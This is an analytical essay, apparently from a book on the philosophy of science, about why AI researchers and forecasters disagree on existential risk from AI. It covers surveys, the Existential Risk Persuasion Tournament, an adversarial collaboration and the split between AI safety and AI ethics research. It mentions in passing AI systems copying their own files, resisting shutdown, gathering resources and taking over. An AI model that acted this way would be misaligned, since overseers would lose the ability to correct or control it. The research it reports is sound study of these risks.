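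The clusters are groups of beliefs rather than groups of researchers, and one person can hold beliefs from both. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25. At that level, one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. In the table, 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought these risks were overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Such a person might think that a 1% chance of catastrophe deserves serious work and that talk of 50% is exaggerated.

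*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which Luye Bao and colleagues looked for groups of people instead. The largest group, at 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI.

### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

Field also asked how well respondents knew four terms from AI safety. Of all respondents, 33% had at most heard of the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. It was 63% for instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. It was 77% for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what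 humanity would want if we were wiser and better informed.

People who knew these terms were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Of those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% expected future AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some experts may be sceptical more because they don't know the research than because they disagree with it.

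In this rationalist explanation, someone learns the argument that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, sees that it is good, and starts to worry. A sociologist could reverse the order, since people who are already worried, or who take a job in AI safety, will learn the vocabulary. Similarly, Catholics are probably more likely than average to be able to define "transubstantiation", and few of them became Catholic because they learned the word.

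Sceptics can draw a similar argument from Field's survey. The safety researchers knew somewhat less than the others about the harder machine-learning concepts, such as Markov random fields. If unfamiliarity with safety research explains Ben's lack of concern, a sceptic can say that unfamiliarity with machine learning explains Ada's concern. The symmetry rule stops us from accepting one of these explanations and dismissing the other without further evidence.

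The recruitment method may have created part of the link, because people who join a safety fellowship are likely both to be worried and to know the terms. About 26 of the 111 respondents were familiar with scalable oversight, and four of them agreed that we could always turn AIs off. None of the seven safety researchers could have agreed with that statement, because their average was 1.29. If all seven were among the 26, removing them leaves four out of 19, or 21%, compared with 41% of the other respondents. A gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

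Self-selection could create a link between knowing the safety terms and being worried, even without the fellowship. Suppose there are 400 researchers, with 100 in each combination of knowledge and worry, so that the two are unrelated. If 30% of those who are both knowledgeable and worried answer a survey, but 10% of everyone else does, then 75% of the knowledgeable respondents will be worried, compared with 50% of the other respondents.

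### A short reading and a long talk

An experiment can help separate these explanations. If the arguments make people worry, people randomly assigned to read them should become more worried than people assigned to read something else.

Field included such an experiment. Partway through the survey, each respondent read one of four short passages, assigned at random. In one, Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, summarised the fear that AI systems will pursue the wrong goals. In the second, Bill Joy warned about dangerous technologies, mostly other than AI. In the third, Leopold Aschenbrenner described a dramatic near-future scenario. The comparison passage was a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents then rated the nine statements again. They were slightly more concerned than before, but Field found no statistically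 significant effect.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Only 87 people continued past the readings, or about 22 for each passage. Ratings of the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19. Even if each person's ratings before and after the reading were closely correlated, at 0.8, the changes would have a standard deviation of

$$1.19\sqrt{2(1-0.8)} \approx 0.75$$

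To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two passages, the difference would need to be about

$$2.8 \times 0.75 \times \sqrt{2/22} \approx 0.63$$

Academics and safety researchers differed by 1.7 points on this statement. Field was therefore unlikely to detect the passage's effect unless it closed more than a third of that gap. The passage takes less than five minutes to read, and the rationalist can reasonably say that this is too little time to master an argument.

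A longer encounter had a clearer effect. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a talk at Harvard about the danger of human extinction from AI. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, nobody raised it and two lowered it.

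This supports the rationalist's claim that hearing the arguments can make newcomers worry. But no comparison group heard an equally good speaker argue the other side, and some people may have responded to Soares's confidence or the mood of the room. Unlike in Field's survey, people who knew the arguments well were no more worried before the talk than people who didn't. That may be because almost everyone who came was already worried, with a median answer in the 40–60% range.

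### What larger surveys asked

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. One question asked how likely it was that AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but the researchers disagreed widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the mean of the 1,321 answers was 16.2%, and that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

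Small changes of wording can greatly change the answers in these surveys. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this gap as a framing effect. Answers about extinction varied less. AI Impacts asked about it in four slightly different ways, and the medians were all 5% or 10%.

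O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for such probabilities. They think such questions treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and leave them no room to describe the risks in their own terms. In the summer of 2024 they surveyed 4,260 AI researchers and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% named existential risk. Another 4% named alignment and control, 11% malicious use and 9% misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology".

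Their result is compatible with the one from AI Impacts. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry most about misinformation, which is already doing harm. Answers to the open-ended question show what is most on people's minds, but not how many of them think a catastrophe is unlikely.

Researchers' answers to policy questions don't necessarily show whether they expect human extinction. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher might want this because of concerns about jobs or the concentration of power.

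### Who chooses to answer

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them assumed the existential-risk perspective. If many sceptics did the same, the survey would overstate how worried researchers are.

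AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to think that this bias was small. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the organisers paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so people already worried about AI could not have produced that figure by themselves.

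This check is good evidence against one kind of self-selection, but not against Dietterich's. He had presumably thought about the subject a good deal and rejected the survey's framing, and removing enthusiasts from the sample doesn't correct for the absence of people like him. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions another possible bias, that researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve may be more likely to answer.

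O'Donovan and colleagues have the same problem on a larger scale. They invited 99,516 people and report a 7.6% response rate, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They used answers from 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited.

### Assumptions, jobs and arguments

Field's clusters look like Longino's background assumptions. If Ben thinks of AI as a tool, he will see the 12 runs in which the system copied its files as a malfunction that engineers can fix. If Ada thinks of AI as an agent, she will see the same runs as an early sign of a drive that will grow stronger.

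But some of Field's statements are too close to the conclusion to explain it. It's hardly surprising that people who think we can always turn AIs off also think the risks are overstated. The statement that future AIs will have no goals of their own is a better candidate for an explanation, because someone could accept it and still expect a catastrophe, for example if a government used AI to design a weapon.

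O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers about an assumption further from the conclusion, that AGI is inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was the greatest worry for 2% of those who agreed and 10% of those who disagreed. The assumption predicts people's worries, but rather weakly, since the great majority of those who agreed named something other than existential risk or alignment.

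Solomon would look for decision vectors, such as where people work and who trained them. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers who took their first degree in Asia consistently expected human-level AI sooner than those who took it in North America. In the 2023 survey, they also gave higher median estimates of the chance of extinction or disempowerment. We can establish where someone studied without asking their opinion of AI, so place of study passes the first test for an explanation. But it doesn't show which part of the training matters.

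Interviews give a better idea of how a job might influence belief. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, some at the leading AI companies and others mostly at universities. Those at the companies mostly saw a clear path to AI that can do AI research, while the academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers had watched the systems improve firsthand, and said their leaders encouraged them to discuss the dangers. A doctoral student said an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

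In Solomon's terms, giving extra weight to progress you have seen yourself is an empirical vector, and fear of ridicule is a non-empirical one. But the interviewees also told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities to join the companies. These people would have taken the job because of what they already believed, so we can't tell how much working at a company changes anyone's mind.

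"Industry" is also too broad a category. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI could advance beyond our ability to understand or control it, and asks the US government to support work on ways to pace its development. We can't tell from a petition what share of employees agree with it, but working at these companies doesn't always make people dismiss the risk.

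Shared training can also make people agree without giving us much new evidence. Kauk asked 241 AI language models the extinction question from 2023, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers gave. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what people had written, including the published surveys. The same problem applies to a lesser degree to Field's safety researchers. Most of them came from one fellowship, so their agreement should count for less than that of seven people who had never met.

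Kitcher's model helps explain why the dispute was still open. An argument can close a debate only once it is widely available, and most of Field's respondents had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it. The argument had also not persuaded everyone who knew it, since 29% of the people familiar with the idea still expected AIs to be tools without goals. If the argument became common knowledge and experts remained just as divided, Kitcher would have to conclude that it was not the decisive one.

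The surveys support Longino's claim that people with different assumptions about AI draw different conclusions about the risk. They also show some differences by occupation and training, as Solomon would expect. But nearly all of them record each person's views only once, so they can't show whether the assumptions, the jobs or the arguments came first. Forecasting tournaments and structured debates, which give people much more time to consider the arguments, can help with part of this question.

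To help with the rest, a safety fellowship with more suitable applicants than places could survey all its applicants, admit some of the suitable ones by lottery, and survey everyone again a year later. If the applicants all knew the terms and were worried at the start, that would support the sociologist's view that worried people seek out the vocabulary. If the admitted group became much more worried than those who lost the lottery, the fellowship would have changed their minds, though perhaps through new colleagues and job prospects as much as through arguments. To separate the effect of the arguments from that of colleagues and jobs, the organisers could give only the reading list to a third group, also chosen by lottery.

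## Forecasters and AI experts who argued at length and still disagreed

Answering a survey takes a few minutes, so people who dismiss AI risk in one may never have had to answer a good argument for it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, gave 169 people much longer in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half were superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events a few months or years ahead. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that improved other people's forecasts, so anybody with a good argument had a motive to share it.

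The forecasters and AI experts argued for months and hardly changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think the continued disagreement would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, since a bad forecast about 2100 won't embarrass anyone soon. The participants most convinced of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The same explanation would predict that the firmest sceptics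 underestimated how worried others were.

### Who has been right so far

By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Across four tests of this progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. One of the tests was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

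The experts' better forecasts of AI progress don't show that they are probably right about extinction, because experts were further off than superforecasters about climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Solomon would expect this pattern if specialists give extra weight to progress in their own field. That habit would have made the experts' forecasts more accurate on AI, which advanced quickly, but less accurate on carbon capture, which advanced slowly.

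Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy barely correlated with their beliefs about long-term risks. This fits Kitcher's condition that neither side reasons noticeably better early in a dispute, though accuracy over three years is only a rough sign of how well someone reasons about risks over a century.

### Eight weeks with the other side

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly taken in the case for AI risk. The institute therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, a method the psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered, in April and May 2023. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* describes how opponents using this method work out exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would resolve the matter, and look for it together.

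Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had given good reasons. They also recruited 11 "concerned" AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, whom they expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned group.

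The participants debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a call, usually moderated, with someone from the other group. On these calls they had to summarise the other person's view. The organisers paid them by the hour. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse so deep that, for a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world economy below \$1 trillion a year.

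| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

At the end of the project, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate of the risk than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to a change outside the project, as governments and the public started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

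The two sides don't seem to have disagreed because they misunderstood each other. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. Both groups, for example, named the difficulty of killing everybody as a leading reason for doubt. But a person can summarise an argument without appreciating how strong it is, and some participants complained that their opponents had missed the point.

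The two groups also agreed about more than the table shows. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. These outcomes included extinction and the loss of half the population. The groups differed much more about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

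Adversarial collaborations seldom end with one side adopting the other's view. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars in those collaborations could usually run a study to test the disputed point, while the people arguing about AI could only look for events that might test it later.

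### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 such events. For each of the most promising ones, everyone estimated how likely it was to happen, nearly always by 2030, and what they would think of the risk if it did.

One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer could be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Some much-discussed events, such as faster economic growth in the United States by 2030, would not have changed the median member's estimate of the risk in either group.

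There is a mathematical reason why no event could be expected to move the sceptics far. If $U$ is a catastrophe and $C$ is some earlier event, a consistent person's probabilities must satisfy

$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(U \mid \text{not } C)$$

Suppose a sceptic puts $P(U)$ at 0.1% and would raise it to 1% if $C$ happened. Then $P(C)$ can be at most 10%, because 1% times $P(C)$ can't exceed 0.1%. Anyone who is nearly certain that $U$ won't happen must therefore think they are unlikely to see evidence that would greatly raise their estimate.

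Both groups expected their own peers' views to affect their forecasts a good deal. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters as a group would change their minds about AI risk. If they did, the median sceptic would put the risk at 1%, and if they didn't, at 0.02%. For the concerned group, one of the most informative questions was whether respected AI alignment researchers would change their minds, which would bring the median estimate down to 6%. A sociologist might call this conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would take a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence. People would give the same answers in either case, so the forecasts can't show which explanation is right.

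The two groups based their forecasts on different comparisons. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

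### Arguments taken from podcasts

In *Why They Disagree* (first released in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied the dispute without bringing anyone together. They used three AI models to extract arguments about AI from the first 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's long-interview podcast. The models divided each argument into premises, including unstated ones, and sorted the premises by type. They then compared more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to look for the premises at the root of each disagreement.

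| Type of premise | Average share of the premises | Average share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The remaining disagreements are about definitions. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy give risk estimates that are about as far apart as possible, but both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from the failure of a bad one. In arguments about AI companions, speakers seemed to disagree more about values and definitions, such as what counts as a real relationship, but there were too few of these arguments to be sure.

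Koçak and colleagues point out that the adversarial collaboration also found a dispute about causes and forecasts rather than morals. This is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because the collaboration asked for probabilities, and someone who didn't mind extinction could still have forecast it at 25%. What the sceptics wrote is better evidence. One of them compared a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die with a 25% chance, and called both "too damn high".

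Longino would want to know where the causal premises came from. The models would presumably class the assumption that prehistoric hunters were male as factual, even if it came from an anthropologist's values. To find out whether values also shape causal premises about AI, researchers could ask people about their values on unrelated subjects and see whether the answers predict which premises they accept. Koçak and colleagues can show that LeCun expects gradual progress and Yampolskiy doesn't, but they say they are not explaining why speakers argue as they do.

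### How far the project met Longino's norms

The adversarial collaboration is the closest thing to an experiment on Longino's norms of public venues, uptake, shared standards and tempered equality. It provided a venue, but the discussion was private and the published extracts are anonymous.

Uptake is harder to judge. The moderators made people restate their opponents' views, but Longino also expects beliefs to change in response to criticism, and few did. One exception was a concerned participant who lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species died out once humans appeared. But if a sceptic understands an objection, thinks it over and finds it weak, it's not clear what more she could do to meet the norm.

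Both sides accepted exact rules for deciding the answers to the short-term questions. They had no shared standard for how much weight to give a long theoretical argument, and their estimates of the probability of catastrophe depended heavily on that weight.

The groups were the same size, but the organisers didn't treat them equally. They asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century in history. They also arranged three sessions for the sceptics to question experts on AI risk from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The concerned group had no equivalent. This difference should have made the sceptics more worried, so it can't explain why they held firm, but it may help explain why the concerned group did. The project also left out people who reject numerical forecasts of extinction.

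The result suggests a limit to what Longino's norms can do. Open criticism seems to be good at finding background assumptions, but much less good at changing them when there is nothing independent to check them against. Criticism corrected Longacre's account of prehistoric pottery because Margaret Hardin could watch living potters. The participants in the collaboration brought their assumptions into the open just as successfully, but none of them could observe how a far more intelligent AI treats people. Longino never promised that criticism would produce agreement, though, and eight weeks is a short time for a community to reach it.

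The result is worse for a simple rationalism, which holds that people who share their evidence and understand each other's arguments should agree unless somebody has made a mistake. A rationalist would have to say who made the mistake, and the tournament's scores don't help, because accurate forecasters were no more likely to be on one side than the other.

### Different starting probabilities

A more careful rationalist can reply that reasonable people who start with different probabilities needn't agree quickly. Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start with the same probabilities must agree if they know each other's current probabilities, and know that they know them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of shared starting probabilities problematic, and the theorem doesn't apply without it.

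Bayes's theorem shows how long a difference can last. A probability of 25% is the same as odds of 1 to 3, and 0.1% is the same as odds of 1 to 999. When a person learns some evidence $E$, her odds change like this:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(E \mid U)}{P(E \mid \text{not } U)}$$

Suppose Ada starts with a 25% probability of catastrophe and Ben with 0.1%. Both think a new discovery is ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, which is a likelihood ratio of ten. Ada goes up to 77% and Ben to 1%. Neither has made a mistake, but they are now 76 percentage points apart instead of 25. Ben would need four independent discoveries of this strength in all to reach 91%.

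So a lack of convergence in eight weeks doesn't show that anyone was irrational. But if the participants had differed only in where they started, they should have agreed about the likelihood ratios, and it seems they didn't. For the METR question, we can estimate the ratios from each group's median answers:

| Group | Chance that testers find the dangerous abilities | Risk of catastrophe if they do | Risk if they don't | Likelihood ratio |
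|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | about 9 |
| Concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | about 1.1 |

These figures are rough, because the medians in the same row may come from different people, but the difference is large. A likely reason is that the concerned group already accepted the theory that capable AI would tend to act this way. A demonstration would add little for them, but it would be the first real confirmation for a sceptic who distrusted the theory. This is what Longino means by saying that evidence depends on background assumptions.

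The starting probabilities also need an explanation. A rationalist may say that it is reasonable to start from either the slowness of most change or the fate of large mammals. On that view neither side made an error, but the view doesn't explain why Ben chose one comparison and Ada the other.

### Pooling judgments instead of discussing them

Solomon would not have expected much from the discussion. In *Groupthink versus The Wisdom of Crowds* (2006), she argued that people who deliberate together often feel pressure to agree, and often keep relevant facts to themselves. A group may do better by combining its members' independent judgments, for instance by voting or averaging. She valued dissent more for the dissenters' data and insights, which a consensus might lose, than for the debate it provokes.

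The tournament gives Solomon some support. On the questions that the Forecasting Research Institute could score, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, though no more accurate than extending the current trend. But the participants had already spent months in discussion, so this result compares pooled judgments with individual ones, while Solomon's claim compares pooling with deliberation. A fairer test would compare the median of the forecasts people made before they talked to anyone with the median afterwards.

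Pooling also works less well when a group has split in two. The median of all 22 final estimates in the adversarial collaboration is 2.2%, which falls in the small gap between the highest sceptic's estimate and the lowest concerned participant's. The mean is about 12%. If the organisers had invited twice as many people from one side as from the other, the median would have fallen within the larger side's range. The pooled figure therefore depends heavily on the choice of whom to count and how to combine their answers.

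Solomon's argument also requires the judgments to be independent. If the errors of $n$ people have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent people. With 11 people and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1.8. Nobody knows the real correlation, but the concerned participants came largely through one foundation and its contacts, and the sceptics all came from one tournament. It is probably best to report the two medians separately, which would also preserve the dissent that Solomon wants to keep.

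### Opinions in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a larger panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which it plans to survey for three years. *Introducing LEAP* also provides a small example of uptake of criticism. A critic writing as "titotal" found an error in how the institute had presented one of the panel's questions, and the institute revised its report.

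In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the panel forecast how important AI would be by 2040, using a ten-point scale on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The gap between the groups roughly halved in nine months. The median date for artificial general intelligence, if it arrives this century, was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts.

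The groups were also fairly close on moderate harms. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did \$100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62%. They may still disagree about extinction, as the two sides did in 2023 even though they agreed about many less extreme outcomes.

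The experts also estimated the chance of a much larger disaster, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Their median was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If sceptics' estimates depend on the speed of progress in a similar way, part of the disagreement may be about how fast AI will improve, and both sides will know much more about that by 2030.

The superforecasters' change of opinion on AI's importance came during a period of rapid progress. In spring 2026, for example, the panel forecast the length of the longest software task that an AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecasts were between 3 and 4 hours, and Anthropic's Mythos model passed 3 hours before the survey closed. The panel's answers can't prove that results like this changed the superforecasters' minds, but the sceptics of 2023 had said that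 demonstrations would persuade them more than theoretical arguments.

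## AI safety and AI ethics as separate research communities

The forecasters and AI experts disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is, but they were all willing to spend weeks on the question. Many researchers who study AI's effects on society think the question already gets too much attention. They work on harms that AI is causing now, such as biased decisions and intrusive surveillance, in a field usually called AI ethics. AI safety here means research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Suppose Ada tests whether AI agents resist shutdown, while Ben audits software that employers use to screen job applicants. They could agree about every probability and still each think the other is working on the wrong problem.

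Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the two fields to different origins. AI safety began with writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who feared that a superintelligent machine could wipe out humanity. Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, also strongly influenced the field. AI ethics draws on applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of technology. If hiring software rejects too many women, a safety researcher is likely to say that its designers gave it the wrong objective, while an ethics researcher is more likely to ask whose interests the objective served and how past discrimination got into the data.

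### Distraction or shared causes

The main complaint from the ethics side is that talk of catastrophe is a distraction. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, cited in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), was titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The computer scientist Sasha Luccioni titled her TED talk that year "AI is dangerous, but not for the reasons you think". As Roytburg and Miller set out the argument, talent, money and attention are limited, and AI is already harming people, many of them from groups that had previously been mistreated. On this view, prioritizing an unlikely future disaster delays help for those people.

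This complaint is partly factual, since it assumes that work on catastrophe takes resources away from work on present harms. Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 papers purely about safety and 2,959 purely about ethics at twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, so safety research has evidently not crowded ethics out of the conferences. But these counts don't measure funding or politicians' attention.

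Safety researchers complain in turn that ethics researchers ask for things like justice and inclusion without saying what an engineer should change in the system. They also have two replies to the charge of distraction. One is that the same research can serve both purposes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda for people already worried about extinction, openly neglects many other social issues but claims that many of its principles have "concrete, present-day analogues in safety and ethics". For example, a method for supervising a very powerful AI system might also help a regulator check Ben's hiring software.

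The other reply is that present harms and future catastrophes share causes. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, made a case of this kind at a conference on AI ethics. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by AI, from an accumulative one, in which manipulation, surveillance, lost trust, economic disruption and rights violations slowly weaken society until it collapses for good. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include feedback that worsens the damage but omit feedback that would slow it. For example, people who were losing their jobs and rights would probably organise and fight back.

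Even if Jedlička is wrong, the shared-causes reply gives people who fear a gradual collapse a good reason to care about Ben's audits, but it gives people who fear a sudden takeover much less reason, because fair hiring software would do little to prevent one. Ben could also use the reply to argue that if present harms lead to catastrophe, the best way to prevent it may be to give more money to people like him.

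### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured how separately the two fields work. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 conference papers. They called a paper mixed if it matched both safety and ethics keywords, and only 609 (9.5%) did. They then took the 4,564 authors with more than one paper and linked those who had written a paper together.

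They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within one community. Their other percentages imply that, of every 100 collaborations, about 47 joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors and 17 crossed between the fields. If authors had chosen partners without regard to field, about 49 would have crossed. The gap looks large, but the way they measured it has two problems.

The labels are partly circular, because Roytburg and Miller classified authors by all the papers they had written, including joint ones. By their definitions, 2,328 of the 4,564 authors (51%) were mixed. A purely safety author and a purely ethics author could never have written a paper together, because the joint paper would have made at least one of them mixed. The 17 crossings must therefore involve mixed authors, and since 47, 36 and 17 already add up to 100, Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned each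 mixed author to one side or the other. A joint paper also makes its authors more likely to get the same label. If Ada and Ben had each written two papers, one of them together, half the evidence about each would be the same paper. A fairer test would classify the authors in each pair by the papers they wrote separately.

Second, most of their safety papers are not obviously about catastrophe. The keywords include "interpretability", "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into breaking its rules) and even "testing". A paper on stopping a chatbot from producing harmful content counts as a safety paper even if its author has never thought about extinction.

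Roytburg and Miller also looked at the chains of co-authors that connect the two fields. To see what chance alone would produce, they kept every collaboration as it was and assigned the field labels at random.

| Measure | Actual labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest chains between the fields that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest chains that run through the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
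| Pairs of one safety and one ethics author within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

They conclude that the connection between the fields is fragile because it depends on a few people. Their abstract attributes the connection to 5% of papers, but the results concern authors. The random labels give nearly the same figures, so most of this dependence comes from how scientists generally collaborate, with a few very busy people connecting everyone else.

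The last row is better evidence of a divide, though the divide it suggests is modest. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors were within five steps of each other, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety authors. An ethics author was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety author than of another ethics author. The two fields seem to collaborate less than chance would predict, but the headline figure of 83% probably exaggerates the gap.

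### Safety research that isn't about extinction

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that people have come to identify AI safety too closely with existential risk. They say this misleads the public about what the field does, may drive away researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and may lead people who doubt the predictions of extinction to oppose safety measures in general.

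Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them into eight groups by the type of risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example how to train an image classifier when some photographs are mislabelled. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, and included the few papers on hostile superintelligence. They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of the work engineers have long done on aircraft and medicines.

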